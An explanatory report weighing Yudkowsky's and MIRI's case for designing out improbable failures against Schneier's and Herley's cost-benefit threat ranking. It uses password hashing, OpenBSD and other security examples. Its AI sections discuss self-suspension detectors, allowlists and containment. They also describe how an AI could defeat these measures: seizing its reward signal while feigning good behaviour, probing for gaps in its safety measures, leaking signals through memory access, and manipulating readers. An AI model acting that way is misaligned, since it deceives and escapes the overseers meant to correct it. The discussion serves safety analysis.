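# Conservative design against improbable edge cases in security and AI safety

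## The dispute over very unlikely failures

In computer security and AI safety, conservative design means building a system to stay safe even under unlikely conditions. Engineers spend time and money preparing for events that may never happen, such as an input no ordinary user would type, a rare coincidence of faults, or an AI system that becomes far more capable overnight. Security specialists have long argued over when this effort makes sense, and people who work on the safety of advanced AI now debate the same question.

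Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, recorded a short version of this dispute in 2017. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a security professional, includes his aside about a real conversation on measuring how fast an AI system under development was improving. He worried that the system might make a breakthrough overnight, while it ran unattended, and do too much thinking before any human looked at it. The other person replied that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) seemed unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky recalls answering that a designer should not have to guess the speed. The code should do no harm at any speed, so he wanted the system to suspend itself after a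 set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer.

The other speaker is unnamed and gets only one sentence in the dialogue, so the anecdote is hardly a fair test of his view. It does show how the two men disagreed, since he offered an estimate of how likely an overnight leap was and Yudkowsky declined to use one. Yudkowsky could have agreed that such a leap was very improbable and kept his proposal unchanged. His critic could have accepted the principle and still asked how much work the mechanism would take, and what else the programmers might have built in the same weeks.

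### The basic terms

An edge case is an input, state or event far outside what a system normally encounters. Examples include the overnight breakthrough and a megabyte of text sent to a program whose author expected a kilobyte.

An adversary is an agent that looks for ways to make a system fail. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of the term. One covers any person, group, organisation or government that conducts detrimental activities or intends to. Another covers an "entity" that works to defeat the protections around information, which is broad enough to include software as well as people.

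The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail. Bruce Schneier, the American cryptographer and security writer who coined the term, contrasts this habit in *The Security Mindset* (2008) with ordinary engineering, which focuses on making things work. His best-known example is a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company mailed a tube of live ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send them to anyone he named. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

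In a third case from the essay, a student on a security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. She wrote up how a thief might exploit this, and asked whether such lax security might still make sense for the dealership. Schneier had doubts about her analysis because he did not know who would be liable or what the insurance covered, but he thought answering those questions took knowledge of the car trade. He cared more that she had noticed the weakness and asked about it. He thus treats noticing a weakness and judging whether it matters as separate skills, and a person can be very good at one and poor at the other.

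*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) later found a similar division in interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. The term had no common definition, and the researchers sorted the answers into three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much a flaw matters in its wider setting. Because the interviewees already claimed the trait, the study describes how they understand it and cannot establish that it makes systems safer. Everyone in the dispute over edge cases agrees that somebody should look for odd failures, and nearly all the disagreement is about evaluation.

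Yudkowsky uses the term in a more demanding way. He divides the mindset into "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one, and a rarer skill, "deep security", which means removing the assumptions on which a system's safety rests. He says the division is his own. As he describes it, a designer with the deeper skill would change the dealership's procedure without first working out whether a thief was likely to exploit it. Schneier leaves open whether the designer should work that out first.

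The usual tool for evaluation is a threat model, a statement of who might attack, with what means and aims, and which attacks the defence must stop. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. Schneier (2025), in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, describes it as working out which security measures make sense in a particular situation, given the possible risks and defences and the costs of both. He adds that it keeps experts from being "distracted by irrelevant risks", so on his account a good threat model deliberately leaves some risks out.

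People may then disagree about what a threat model leaves out. A January 2023 post by Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "threat models"*, discusses Threema, a Swiss encrypted messaging app with more than 10 million users. Researchers had found seven attacks on its protocol, under three different threat models. The company answered that the protocol was no longer in use and that most of the attacks assumed "extensive and unrealistic prerequisites". Schneier pointed out that the protocol was out of use because the researchers had told Threema about the flaws and Threema had updated it.

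### Random inputs and selected inputs

The MIRI dialogue uses an example in round numbers to explain why a competent person would worry about a failure that needs a one-in-a-trillion input. A program accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or about 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of these make the program do something its designer did not intend. There are then many more bad inputs than atoms in the observable universe, but they make up only 10^−2,300 of all possible inputs.

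A bad input turns up on average once in 10^2,300 random tries. If the program received a billion random inputs every second, that would take 10^2,291 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, concludes that the program will not reach a misbehaving state before the universe ends. The margin is so wide that no revision of cosmology would change this conclusion.

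The rarity of bad inputs protects a program when its inputs are random, but the same program with the same bug loses that protection when someone who has read the code chooses the input. Suppose the bad inputs are exactly those in which some 7,670 particular bits have particular values, while the other 330 or so can be anything (330 free bits give roughly 10^100 combinations). Someone who knows this can set the 7,670 bits and trigger the bug on the first attempt.

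This assumes that the attacker understands the system completely, but partial understanding is often enough if the system leaks a little information at each step. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), describes a program that checks a 20-character password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess that begins correctly therefore takes slightly longer to fail. If each character is one of the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, there are 95^20 possible passwords, or about 4 × 10^39. An attacker who can time the refusals can find each character within 95 trials and the whole password within 1,900, multiplied by the number of repetitions needed to average out network delays. No single step is improbable, even though guessing the whole password blindly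 would be practically impossible.

When her philanthropist friend concludes that the programmer must outwit a clever opponent, Coral replies that the optimisation matters more than the adversary. Any process that makes rare cases occur more often than they would by chance has the same effect as an adversary, and this report calls such a process selection. An attacker's search is a clear example. An AI system that searches for whatever scores best on its objective might be another, and much of the AI side of the dispute is about whether it is.

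Readers of Schneier's 2008 essay found a limit to this point within hours. Several objected that good engineers think about failure too. One reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as soil that gives way in a flood or lightning that strikes a power line, while security people study failures that someone causes on purpose. But he also thought it was often better in practice to listen to the engineer, because natural and freak failures are often orders of magnitude more likely than malicious misuse. Selection can make an improbable failure probable, but this does not mean that somebody is selecting for every improbable failure, or that protection against deliberate failures should be funded first.

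### Three positions and what divides them

Yudkowsky and the Arbital article hold that designers of high-stakes systems should remove any very unlikely failure they find, without estimating its odds, because its mere possibility shows that something is wrong with the design. A view more common in commercial security is that defenders should rank threats by what attackers stand to gain and what an attack costs them. Schneier (2010) similarly complains in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* that worst-case thinking is "only half of the cost-benefit equation". A commenter under the Arbital article holds that effort on AI safety is scarce and should go first to the failures most likely to ruin a project.

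The writer who named the security mindset also criticizes acting on every disaster it helps people imagine. These positions are consistent, because noticing a possible failure takes little effort and fixing it may take much more.

The dispute is only partly about whether anything will search for rare failures. If nothing searches for the bad kilobyte, a defender who ranks threats has no reason to act on a probability of 10^−2,300. The Arbital article recommends fixing the bug anyway, and it applies the same rule to software for space probes, which face no intelligent attacker. Its argument depends on what a bug reveals about the design as well as on who might exploit it. Evidence that AI systems do not search out rare failures would therefore weaken the argument but not refute it.

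The likelihood of sudden jumps in AI capability matters most to the commenter, who finds the usual claims about "fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI ability, typically to far beyond the human level) "pretty implausible". A "sudden jump" can mean either a gain far above the trend or a gain that comes faster than the system's overseers can respond. A system that improves on trend may still improve faster than a team can respond if the team checks it only once a month, while overseers may have plenty of time to deal with a gain far above trend that takes a year to arrive. Yudkowsky's overnight case is about response time, since the programmers are asleep, so a forecaster could be right that AI progress follows a smooth curve without having answered him.

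The dispute also concerns whether very small numbers can be trusted. The figure of 10^−2,300 follows from the premise that inputs have no connection with misbehaviour, and it is worthless without that premise. Coral gives a more ordinary example. She reduces the belief that nobody can guess a password to two factual claims: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to predict as 50 coin tosses), and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. Fifty bits allow about 10^15 equally likely passwords, so a trillion guesses at one of them succeed about one time in a thousand. The limit of a trillion rests on three further claims: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about 780 billion tries. If the attacker instead steals the password file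 and tests guesses on her own machines, none of these limits applies, and the one-in-a-thousand estimate no longer holds.

People can check parts of the password estimate, but nobody in the overnight conversation had anything comparable. "Unlikely" was a judgement about a kind of system that did not yet exist, which is as much a reason to distrust a high figure as the low one.

The remaining disagreement is about cost. The Arbital article concedes that fixing every exotic bug might be a poor use of limited resources in a word processor that holds no private data and that nobody relies on for critical work; its developers could wait for a customer to complain. It reserves the strict rule for space probes, reactor controls and advanced AI, where a failure is catastrophic and developers can't wait for one to happen. The commenter accepts that the stakes in AI are high, but notes that some approaches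 to controlling AI would make systems a hundred times as expensive to run. The commenter considers that expense a likely deal-breaker in itself, to be dealt with before the failures that trouble only a security specialist.

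## The case for designing out unlikely failures whatever their odds

In MIRI's dialogue, the philanthropist Amber twice tries to restate the case for worrying about edge cases as a claim about probability, and each time Coral answers that this is not quite right. Amber first suggests that attacks that look ridiculously improbable are sometimes likelier than they seem. Later she compares a weird failure to a canary in a coal mine, because a flaw that shows up in a far-fetched thought experiment probably has more realistic variants.

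In both of Amber's versions, an edge case matters because some attack is probable. Coral's reason would hold even if no attack were probable. Suppose a security professional believes that nothing in one part of an operating system's code can crash the whole machine, and then somebody shows her a strange input to that code that does. Her belief was false, so everything she inferred from it is now in doubt, including any estimate of how often the code will misbehave.

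Yudkowsky calls the reasoning behind a designer's confidence a "safety-story" and wants it to rest on as few assumptions as possible, though his character Coral grants that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

### The password file

The obvious way for a computer to check passwords is to compare what the user types with a file of everyone's passwords. A programmer who imagines an attacker reading that file may move it to a protected part of the disk. Security then depends on nobody ever getting past the protection. Coral would dislike this however good the protection was. The protection code runs less often than the rest, so it may contain more bugs, and there may be a way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

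Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, describe how a password file leaked without any attack. It happened on CTSS, an early shared computer at MIT, while Morris was using it. One administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily message shown to users at login. A software design error swapped their temporary files, and for a time every terminal printed the whole password file at login. (Openwall, a computer security project, notes that sources date the accident anywhere from the early 1960s to 1965.) An estimate of how likely a thief was to break in would not have covered this accident. Morris and Thompson add that administrators had to copy the disk to backup tapes, and anyone who got hold of a tape could read it.

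Amber proposes encrypting the file. But the computer must decrypt it to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere. Security then depends on nobody reading both the file and the key. Amber thinks stealing both is harder than stealing one. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys, each with its own hiding place and special code.

Using seven keys instead of two can reduce risk much less than it appears to. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given key. If the chances were independent, an attacker would find two keys one time in a hundred and all seven one time in ten million. Now suppose that one attacker in a hundred discovers how to read the raw disk, bypassing the file system and every hiding place in it, and so gets all the keys at once. The total risk is then about 2 percent with two keys and 1 percent with seven, so the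 five extra keys halve the risk instead of dividing it by a hundred thousand. The reduction may be even smaller, because each key requires more code, and the bug that exposes the raw disk could be in the code that hides one of the extra keys.

Amber's seven keys fail together because they are all in one file system, but splitting a secret can sometimes help. In a comment on MIRI's dialogue on the forum LessWrong, a reader called niconiconi pointed to Shamir's secret sharing, which divides a key among several trustees so that most or all of them must cooperate to use it. If the trustees are different people with different machines, one break-in does not expose every share.

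Coral's own solution is to store a one-way hash of the password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash, so it never has to recover the password. A thief who reads the file cannot log in with the hashes in it. Morris and Thompson had made the same change to the UNIX operating system, which at first kept its passwords in a plain file. They used each password as the key to encrypt a constant, stored the result and discarded the password. They wanted the design to stay safe even if anyone could read both the password file and the program that checked passwords.

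With hashing, security no longer depends on keeping the password file secret, but it still depends on nobody being able to reverse the hash or guess the passwords. Morris and Thompson found that most passwords were easy to guess. Of the 3,289 freely chosen passwords they collected, 2,831 (86 percent) were either short, simple strings or entries in dictionaries and lists of names. Testing one guess took 1.25 milliseconds on a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the time, so an attacker could try a dictionary of 250,000 words in about five minutes.

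They therefore added a salt, a random value that the computer combines with each password before hashing and stores beside the result. Their salt had 12 bits, which gives 4,096 possible versions of every password. An attacker who wants to break into one account can read its salt from the file and has no more work than before. An attacker who tests each guess against a large collection of passwords has up to 4,096 times as much work. The salt also makes preparing a dictionary of hashed words in advance impractical, so the design no longer depends on attackers lacking one, but weak passwords are still easy to guess.

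The server still receives the password at every login and holds it briefly in memory. A former security consultant who commented on MIRI's dialogue as daozaich thought designers should not trust themselves with that either. He sketched a scheme in which the user's browser proves that it knows the password without sending it. But anyone who stole the server's stored values could then impersonate the users, so the scheme again relied on those values staying secret, an assumption that hashing removes. He fixed this by having the server store only a public key, while the browser regenerates the matching private key from the password. He complained that no one was using a proper solution.

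### Mail sent to donotreply.com

Some companies that did not want replies to their automatic email used to give the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com, without owning that domain. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on the Freedom to Tinker blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the domain's owner received all the replies. He also received the notices that mail servers return for misaddressed messages. Some of these notices contained the original message, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

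The owner, Chet Faliszek, had bought the domain in 2000 for fun. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain’t Nobody’s Business But My Own* (2008) summarises a Washington Post report on the messages he received, which included network diagrams and data on security weaknesses from Yardville National Bank. Some people shouted at him for reading messages marked private. He published the best ones on his blog and removed them for anyone who could prove they had donated to an animal charity.

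The companies presumably thought of a stray reply as a harmless failure. The CITP post gives two ways they could have avoided the trouble. They could have thought carefully about what might arrive at the address and realised that some of it was dangerous. Or they could have noticed that mail was going somewhere they didn't control and stopped it without working out the consequences, which would have protected them even if their staff weren't clever enough to foresee the danger. Yudkowsky treats this second approach as a clear example of deep security. Coral says she doesn't know everything a mail system does with an undeliverable message and doesn't want to have to study it. She would ask whether the notices could leave out the original text, and whether anything so sensitive should travel by unencrypted email at all.

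Faliszek does not seem to have set out to attack anyone. A company could have judged correctly that no criminal was likely to register the domain and still have sent him its customers' mail. But this failure was unusually easy to prevent. The companies could have used an address at their own domain, and the internet standard RFC 2606 already listed reserved domain names. The case is good evidence against relying on a guess when the alternative is free, but weak evidence for taking expensive precautions.

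### Crashes in OpenBSD and on a space probe

Yudkowsky's main example from working software is OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. Coral says the developers treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, and Arbital's article on the AI safety mindset gives much the same account.

OpenBSD's security page supports part of this case. A team of six to twelve people has examined the code file by file since 1996, looking more for ordinary bugs than for security holes, and it fixes what it finds without first proving that an attacker could use it. The developers have sometimes learned only months later that an error they had corrected was exploitable. In other cases, a complicated attack failed against OpenBSD because they had already fixed a bug that one of its intermediate steps needed. An OpenBSD slide titled *Code Audited for Errors*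 says it is "not worth deciding" whether a bug is exploitable.

However, the project does not label every crash a security hole. Its patch lists label the fixes for some serious crashes "reliability fix" rather than "security fix". OpenBSD's list from late 2023 uses the reliability label for a bug that could crash the kernel, the core of the operating system. The list for version 7.9 uses it for flaws that let an unauthenticated remote attacker crash isakmpd, a program that negotiates encrypted connections. Plura reports in *OpenBSD 7.9* that a March 2026 patch for a kernel crash in the networking code carried the same label. The developers fixed all of these bugs, so Coral is right that they habitually fix crashes but wrong about how they classify them. The developers also say on their security page that they lack the time to issue a separate patch for every minor fix, but they promise a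 quick patch when a problem is proven and serious.

Their stated reason also differs from Yudkowsky's. They say that writing and releasing a proper security fix typically takes about an hour, so investigating whether a bug is exploitable could easily take longer than fixing it. This reasoning supports the same action as Yudkowsky's argument as long as repairs are quick, but it does not support a repair that would take a year.

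An OpenBSD user, whose comment Vadim Fomin posted under MIRI's dialogue, also objected that OpenBSD crashes programs on purpose. The standard printing function in the C programming language has an old feature, %n, that stores a number in memory. Attackers can abuse it to overwrite memory of their choosing. The Linux and macOS manuals warn programmers about this, but OpenBSD kills any program that uses the feature. Another OpenBSD mechanism, pledge, lets a program declare which system functions it needs, and the system kills the program if it tries to use any other. Crashing a program deliberately limits the damage when someone's belief about it proves false. In October 2026, OpenBSD's developers deleted some debugging and logging features from isakmpd so that pledge could confine it, citing "undiscovered bugs" in the patch notes.

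The NASA example has weaker support. Arbital describes a hypothetical space probe whose operating system will crash if seven planets line up, and claims that NASA would not excuse the bug on the grounds that no such alignment will occur during the mission. The story reappears in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* with four planets and an exploding rocket engine. Neither article cites a NASA document, so the story is safer to read as the author's illustration than as a report of NASA's practice.

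A bug that crashes a mission's software only when two planets align isolates the argument well. Astronomers can calculate alignments far in advance, and nobody can arrange one, so the designers know the odds and no adversary can change them. The only remaining reason to fix the bug is what it reveals about the code. Suppose the software divides by the angle between the planets and crashes when that angle is zero. A faulty sensor could report zero on any day of the mission, so the same mistake has a much more ordinary trigger. But the cause might instead be one mistyped number in a table that the program consults only during alignments, in which case the bug has no ordinary trigger. Arbital's claim that an exotic failure "always means the underlying design is broken" is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that programmers usually can't tell which kind of bug they have until they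 investigate, and by then they may have done most of the work of fixing it.

### Suspension, approval and allowlists for AI

The usual plan for supervising a powerful AI is for people to watch it and press a pause button if something goes wrong. This assumes that the AI cannot become dangerous faster than they can react. To handle the overnight breakthrough, Yudkowsky proposes that the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement, which would remove this assumption. If the mechanism worked as intended, it would stop the system even if the whole improvement took a millisecond.

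He would likewise have an AI that discovers a new ability wait for an operator to approve its use. If the AI could instead use the ability until told to stop, it could do so all night while the operator slept.

An allowlist extends this rule from new abilities to plans. The AI may carry out only the kinds of plan its users have approved, and it generalises cautiously from the approved examples. If programmers listed forbidden plans instead, they would have to foresee every bad one, and they would be most likely to miss some when a sudden gain in ability opened up many options nobody had considered. With an allowlist, the AI leaves those options alone until someone approves them. OpenBSD's pledge works on this principle, although listing the system functions one small program needs is far easier than listing the acceptable plans of a general AI.

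### The omnipotence test

The omnipotence test asks whether an AI would stay harmless if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. The AI can pass by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself; it doesn't have to use the power well. If its designers predict that the AI would do damage, Arbital recommends treating that prediction as a bug now, however unlikely the AI is to gain such power.

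AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an example of a design that fails the test. The agent maximises a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal to teach it to behave. As Arbital recounts, Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. An agent like this might behave perfectly while it is too weak to seize the signal, because pleasing its makers is then its best way to earn reward.

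No AI is omnipotent, so designers can't run the test as an experiment. They have to predict the result from what they know of the AI's goals, and the prediction is only as reliable as that knowledge. Arbital's article applies the same reasoning to searches. If an AI is looking for a way around its safety measures, the program already has a bug, even if its designers are confident that the search will find nothing. They have written a program that spends computing power on trying to harm them.

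The article still recommends barriers as a backup. It says designers should first assume that every barrier will fail and make the AI harmless anyway. Then they should assume they got this wrong and add barriers that would hold against an AI of realistic power. For example, it suggests designing an AI that has no wish to open unapproved channels to the outside world, and also putting the hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case that design fails.

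Barriers come second because their strength depends on how capable the AI is, which designers cannot limit with confidence in advance. According to Arbital, security professionals can make someone's files so hard to read over the internet that a major government has to send a person to break into the apartment. The article expresses doubt that any effort would achieve as much against an opponent that outthinks its guards as people outthink mice. For example, someone who removes every radio from a computer may not know that patterns of memory access can transmit on mobile phone frequencies. Coral follows the same order of priorities in the password example, first making the system safe even if somebody reads the disk and then protecting the disk anyway.

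### Assumptions in the detector

A system that suspends itself after too much improvement must be able to measure improvement. Arbital says only that "it ought to be possible to detect" a sudden gain. This new assumption includes several others. The measure has to cover the abilities that matter and register a gain before the AI acts on it. The programmer who reviews the progress has to be able to tell whether it is safe. Somebody must also choose how much improvement triggers the suspension, which means guessing how much the AI can safely improve between reviews, even though Yudkowsky did not want designers to have to guess how fast it might improve.

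He concedes part of this in the dialogue, where he says some other mistake might stop the system from working as intended, and calls that a better problem to have. He is clearly right in one respect, because programmers can test a detector on small improvements before they rely on it, whereas nobody can test in advance how fast a future AI will improve. However, his argument about the seven keys also applies to the detector. A large and sudden gain is the event most likely to defeat a detector that its makers tested on small gains, so the two failures are not independent. A commenter on Arbital's article doubted that one part of an AI system would far outgrow the others unnoticed. The reply, that the system should detect the gap and suspend itself, also relies on a detector.

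An allowlist relies less on a detector, because the AI refuses unfamiliar actions even if nobody has noticed that its abilities have grown. It depends instead on the permitted actions being harmless. The %n feature is a small example of how this can fail, because it let a program with permission only to print also overwrite memory. Letting an AI send text to people raises a similar worry. According to Arbital, it is extremely likely that an AI far beyond human ability could manipulate anyone who reads what it writes.

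Morris and Thompson ran into the same difficulty with UNIX. They adopted a slower method of encryption to slow down password guessing, but the login program ran it only when the user name was valid. The program took about half a second to respond to a valid name and refused an invalid one immediately, so an outsider could learn which accounts existed. Morris and Thompson fixed this by running the encryption in both cases. Changing a system to remove one assumption can introduce another. The suspension design still looks better than the pause button, because designers can at least examine and test what it depends on.

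### Two kinds of thinking or one scale

Amber objects that Coral's ideas seem cleverer than hers but not different in kind. Coral replies that real categories are often fuzzy and that the distinction holds however one describes it, but she also suggests that many people may never acquire the deeper skill.

John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security course, disputed this in a comment on MIRI's dialogue. He guessed that ordinary and extraordinary paranoia lie on a continuum. Exam scores in his class had a single peak, and he would have expected two if people either had security ability or lacked it. One class is weak evidence, and an exam may test what students memorised more than how they think, but the dialogue offers little evidence for the opposite view. Maxwell also thought most organisations lack even ordinary paranoia. At one company where he worked, an attack succeeded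 because an engineer had used the standard print function on a web page instead of the safe version, and nobody had searched the code for that mistake.

Another commenter, AlexMennen, thought the donotreply.com problem was straightforward enough to count as a failure of ordinary paranoia. A reader named Richard, commenting on the CITP post, doubted that security people think differently from good engineers. He said he already modelled failures as deliberate attacks when he had to guarantee a system's integrity, even when there was no attacker.

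The history of UNIX passwords also fits a continuum better. Morris and Thompson developed their design through a running contest between people inventing attacks and people inventing defences. Ordinary paranoia works this way too, and the contest produced both the hashed password file and several narrower measures. Yudkowsky's distinction seems more useful for sorting defences than for sorting people, because one can ask whether a defence removes an assumption or adds an obstacle without deciding whether its inventor had a rare talent.

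Shallow defences, such as checking that nobody's password is "password", are often worth adding too. Coral makes this point to Amber, and adds that a designer has to guard against both bad passwords and exotic bugs. The 86 percent figure supports her, since hashing alone would have done little for those users.

Coral warns that a shallow rule can backfire. A rule that requires capitals, digits and punctuation rejects a long, strong passphrase such as "correct horse battery staple" and accepts "rA1nbow!". She would measure a password's entropy instead. But an entropy estimate also depends on an assumption about how the password was generated. Morris and Thompson describe an installation that issued users random-looking passwords of eight letters and digits. Searching all such strings would have taken 112 years, but the random number generator had so few starting values that a user tried every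 possible output in about a minute of machine time. A checker that looked only at the characters would have estimated about 41 bits of entropy for each password, when the true figure was under 16.

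## The case for ranking threats by what attackers gain and pay

A designer who follows Coral removes every unsafe assumption she finds, but most people who defend computers know of more weaknesses than they can fix and have to choose which ones to leave alone. They often choose by asking who would carry out an attack, what the attacker would gain and what it would cost.

### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

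Schneier's 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking* opens at a security conference where a moderator asked panellists for their nightmare scenarios. They described large attacks on the power grid, communications and the financial system. Schneier answered later that day that his nightmare was people continuing to talk about their nightmare scenarios.

He defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain. He objects that people who think this way consider only what might go wrong, and ignore the downsides of precautions and the benefits of the risky activity. They also beg the question, because they expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. He adds that the method can justify any policy or its opposite. If planes fly near ash from an Icelandic volcano, one may crash and kill people, but if they stay on the ground,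 organs for transplant will arrive too late and people will die. Finally, he thinks worst-case thinking "validates ignorance", because people focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

Carlo Graziani, a reader, commented that the first and third objections are the same, and he was mostly right. The ash argument works in both directions only because each side leaves out the downsides the other side counts. Someone who counts both can still favour a precaution against a very unlikely event. The companies that sent mail from donotreply.com should have taken such a precaution, since a different address would have cost them almost nothing. Schneier's complaint about ignored downsides is therefore strongest against precautions that are expensive or dangerous in themselves.

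The objection about ignorance challenges Yudkowsky more directly. Coral treats her ignorance of how mail systems work as a reason to change the design, while Schneier worries that people in her position will fill the gap with imagination. But a commenter called kangaroo replied that nobody has a probability distribution for fairly unique events, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. Kangaroo cited the elegant mathematics that banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the financial crisis. Schneier wants people to ask what is likely, but for some events nobody can give an answer that deserves much trust.

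Another reader, Clive Robinson, suggested handling some of these cases without an estimate for each one. He would group improbable events by what they have in common, protect against the group, and generally ignore an event that fits no group. A lightning strike, for example, may be too improbable to plan for, but it can start a fire, and fires are common. Someone who prepares for fire has also prepared for much of what lightning would do. This rule would cover many edge cases in ordinary software, but it gives little help with a failure unlike any other.

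Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change must justify it over the status quo. This rule is awkward to apply to AI because a company that deploys a much more capable system is proposing a change, and so is the critic who wants the system to suspend itself. Before applying it, someone has to decide which of them is defending the status quo.

### How one writer can hold both views

In his essay on the security mindset, Schneier asks people only to notice a weakness and question it, and he leaves the decision about what to do to "domain expertise". He had already published a procedure for that decision in *Beyond Fear* (2003). According to a review of the book, the procedure consists of five questions: what assets someone wants to protect, what the risks to them are, how well a proposed measure reduces those risks, what other risks the measure causes, and what costs and trade-offs it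 imposes. The security mindset helps mostly with the second and fourth questions. Someone using it can notice that a thief could collect somebody's car, and that a new lock may have a flaw of its own, like the extra code in Amber's seven-key scheme. It doesn't help the dealership judge how much inconvenience its customers will put up with.

In *An Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Schneier gives the example of a bulletproof vest. Vests work, but few people wear one because they don't think the protection is worth the money, discomfort and appearance. Grounding all commercial aircraft would also make people safer. It is too extreme as a permanent policy, but he thought it perfectly reasonable in the days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Book Notes*, a summary of *Beyond Fear*, adds his caveat that people with the same information may still choose differently because they have different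 values.

These decisions also depend on who pays when something fails. In his preface to *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III*, Schneier (2013) argues that many basic security questions are at least as much economic as technical. He mentions cash machines in Britain and the Netherlands, where poor regulation let banks pass the cost of fraud to their customers, so the banks had too little reason to secure the machines. A bank in that position could rank threats correctly by its own costs and still neglect one that was ruining its customers.

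### Two billion users and far fewer attackers

Schneier's questions do not include a way to estimate which attacks will happen. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offers one for attackers who want money. He observes that security people often advise each other to think like an attacker but study only how attackers break in. A criminal also has to choose victims and turn a break-in into cash.

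In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley starts from the traditional threat model, in which a single attacker, Mallory, has a list of attacks to use against a single defender, Alice. Blocking every attack is enough to keep Alice safe. It is also necessary if Mallory will keep trying until something works, because he will find any attack she failed to block.

This reasoning fails when applied to everyone online. Herley puts the number of internet users at two billion. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third the number of software developers, each would have a thousand users to target. Most users therefore cannot have a dedicated attacker who patiently tries everything. If they did, blocking all attacks but one would be no better than blocking none, and people who ignore most security advice would suffer constant break-ins, yet most of them escape regular harm.

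Herley admits that hardly anyone believes the strict version. A popular textbook, for instance, tells readers to protect things in proportion to their value. He replies that this qualification is too vague to help defenders decide which attacks to neglect, so they will choose haphazardly.

His criticism applies more directly to advice for users than to Coral's advice for designers. Alice is guarding only her own accounts, but someone who writes an operating system makes decisions for everyone who runs it, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to use it against all of them. Herley could therefore tell a user not to worry about a strange attack on her keyboard and still want the developers of her operating system to fix a strange bug. His position conflicts with Coral's when a fix is expensive and the attack it blocks would work on only a few people.

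### The profit condition

An attacker who wants money will continue only if the attacks pay on average. Herley writes this as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding victims and converting access into money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack costs $1 per person, works on one person in a thousand and yields $500 each time it works. The average gain is 50 cents, so the attacker loses 50 cents on every attempt. The attack works, and there are people it would rob, but nobody can make a living from it.

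If the possible gain were infinite or the attack cost nothing, the condition would rule nothing out, and Alice would again have to block everything. Herley thinks neither is true of cybercrime. If sending spam really cost nothing, it would overwhelm all other traffic, but there is far less spam than that. A script may find dozens of victims in a day at almost no cost, but he sees no reason to expect it to find dozens more each day after that.

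Much depends on how an attack's cost grows with the number of targets. Herley calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs only slightly more, or C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the total cost of attacking N people. Mass phishing emails, viruses and worms are scalable. An attack that takes some effort for each victim is not scalable, because its total cost rises in proportion to N. Examples include standing behind people to watch them type and researching where someone went to school to answer a security question.

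He thinks everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks, since they reach everyone. Fortunately, they are a minority of the attacks people have invented, and attacks on millions of people are easy to notice. Defenders who want to save effort should look for attacks to ignore among those that take work for each victim. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly concludes that only a tiny fraction of users will ever meet such an attack.

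This gives defenders a reason to value measures that Yudkowsky might class as mere obstacles. Address space layout randomisation shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory, so an attack prepared for one machine may fail on the next. A determined attacker may still break into one machine, but Herley notes that the measure turns scalable attacks into ones that do not scale, and for most users this may be nearly as good as removing them.

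### Finding the targets worth attacking

An attacker who has to work for each victim can't afford many failures, and he can't see in advance who will be profitable. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and bring in more than its average cost. The attacker has to guess from signs he can observe, such as an address or an occupation. Let d be the fraction of the population that is viable, and T the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the business to pay. When d is small, the signs have to satisfy

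P{signs | viable} ≥ (T/d) × P{signs | not viable}

In words, the signs must be at least T/d times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. Herley's example has one viable target in 10,000 and an attacker who needs one success in every 20 attacks. Then T/d is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500. (The exact figure is about 526, because the formula drops some small terms.)

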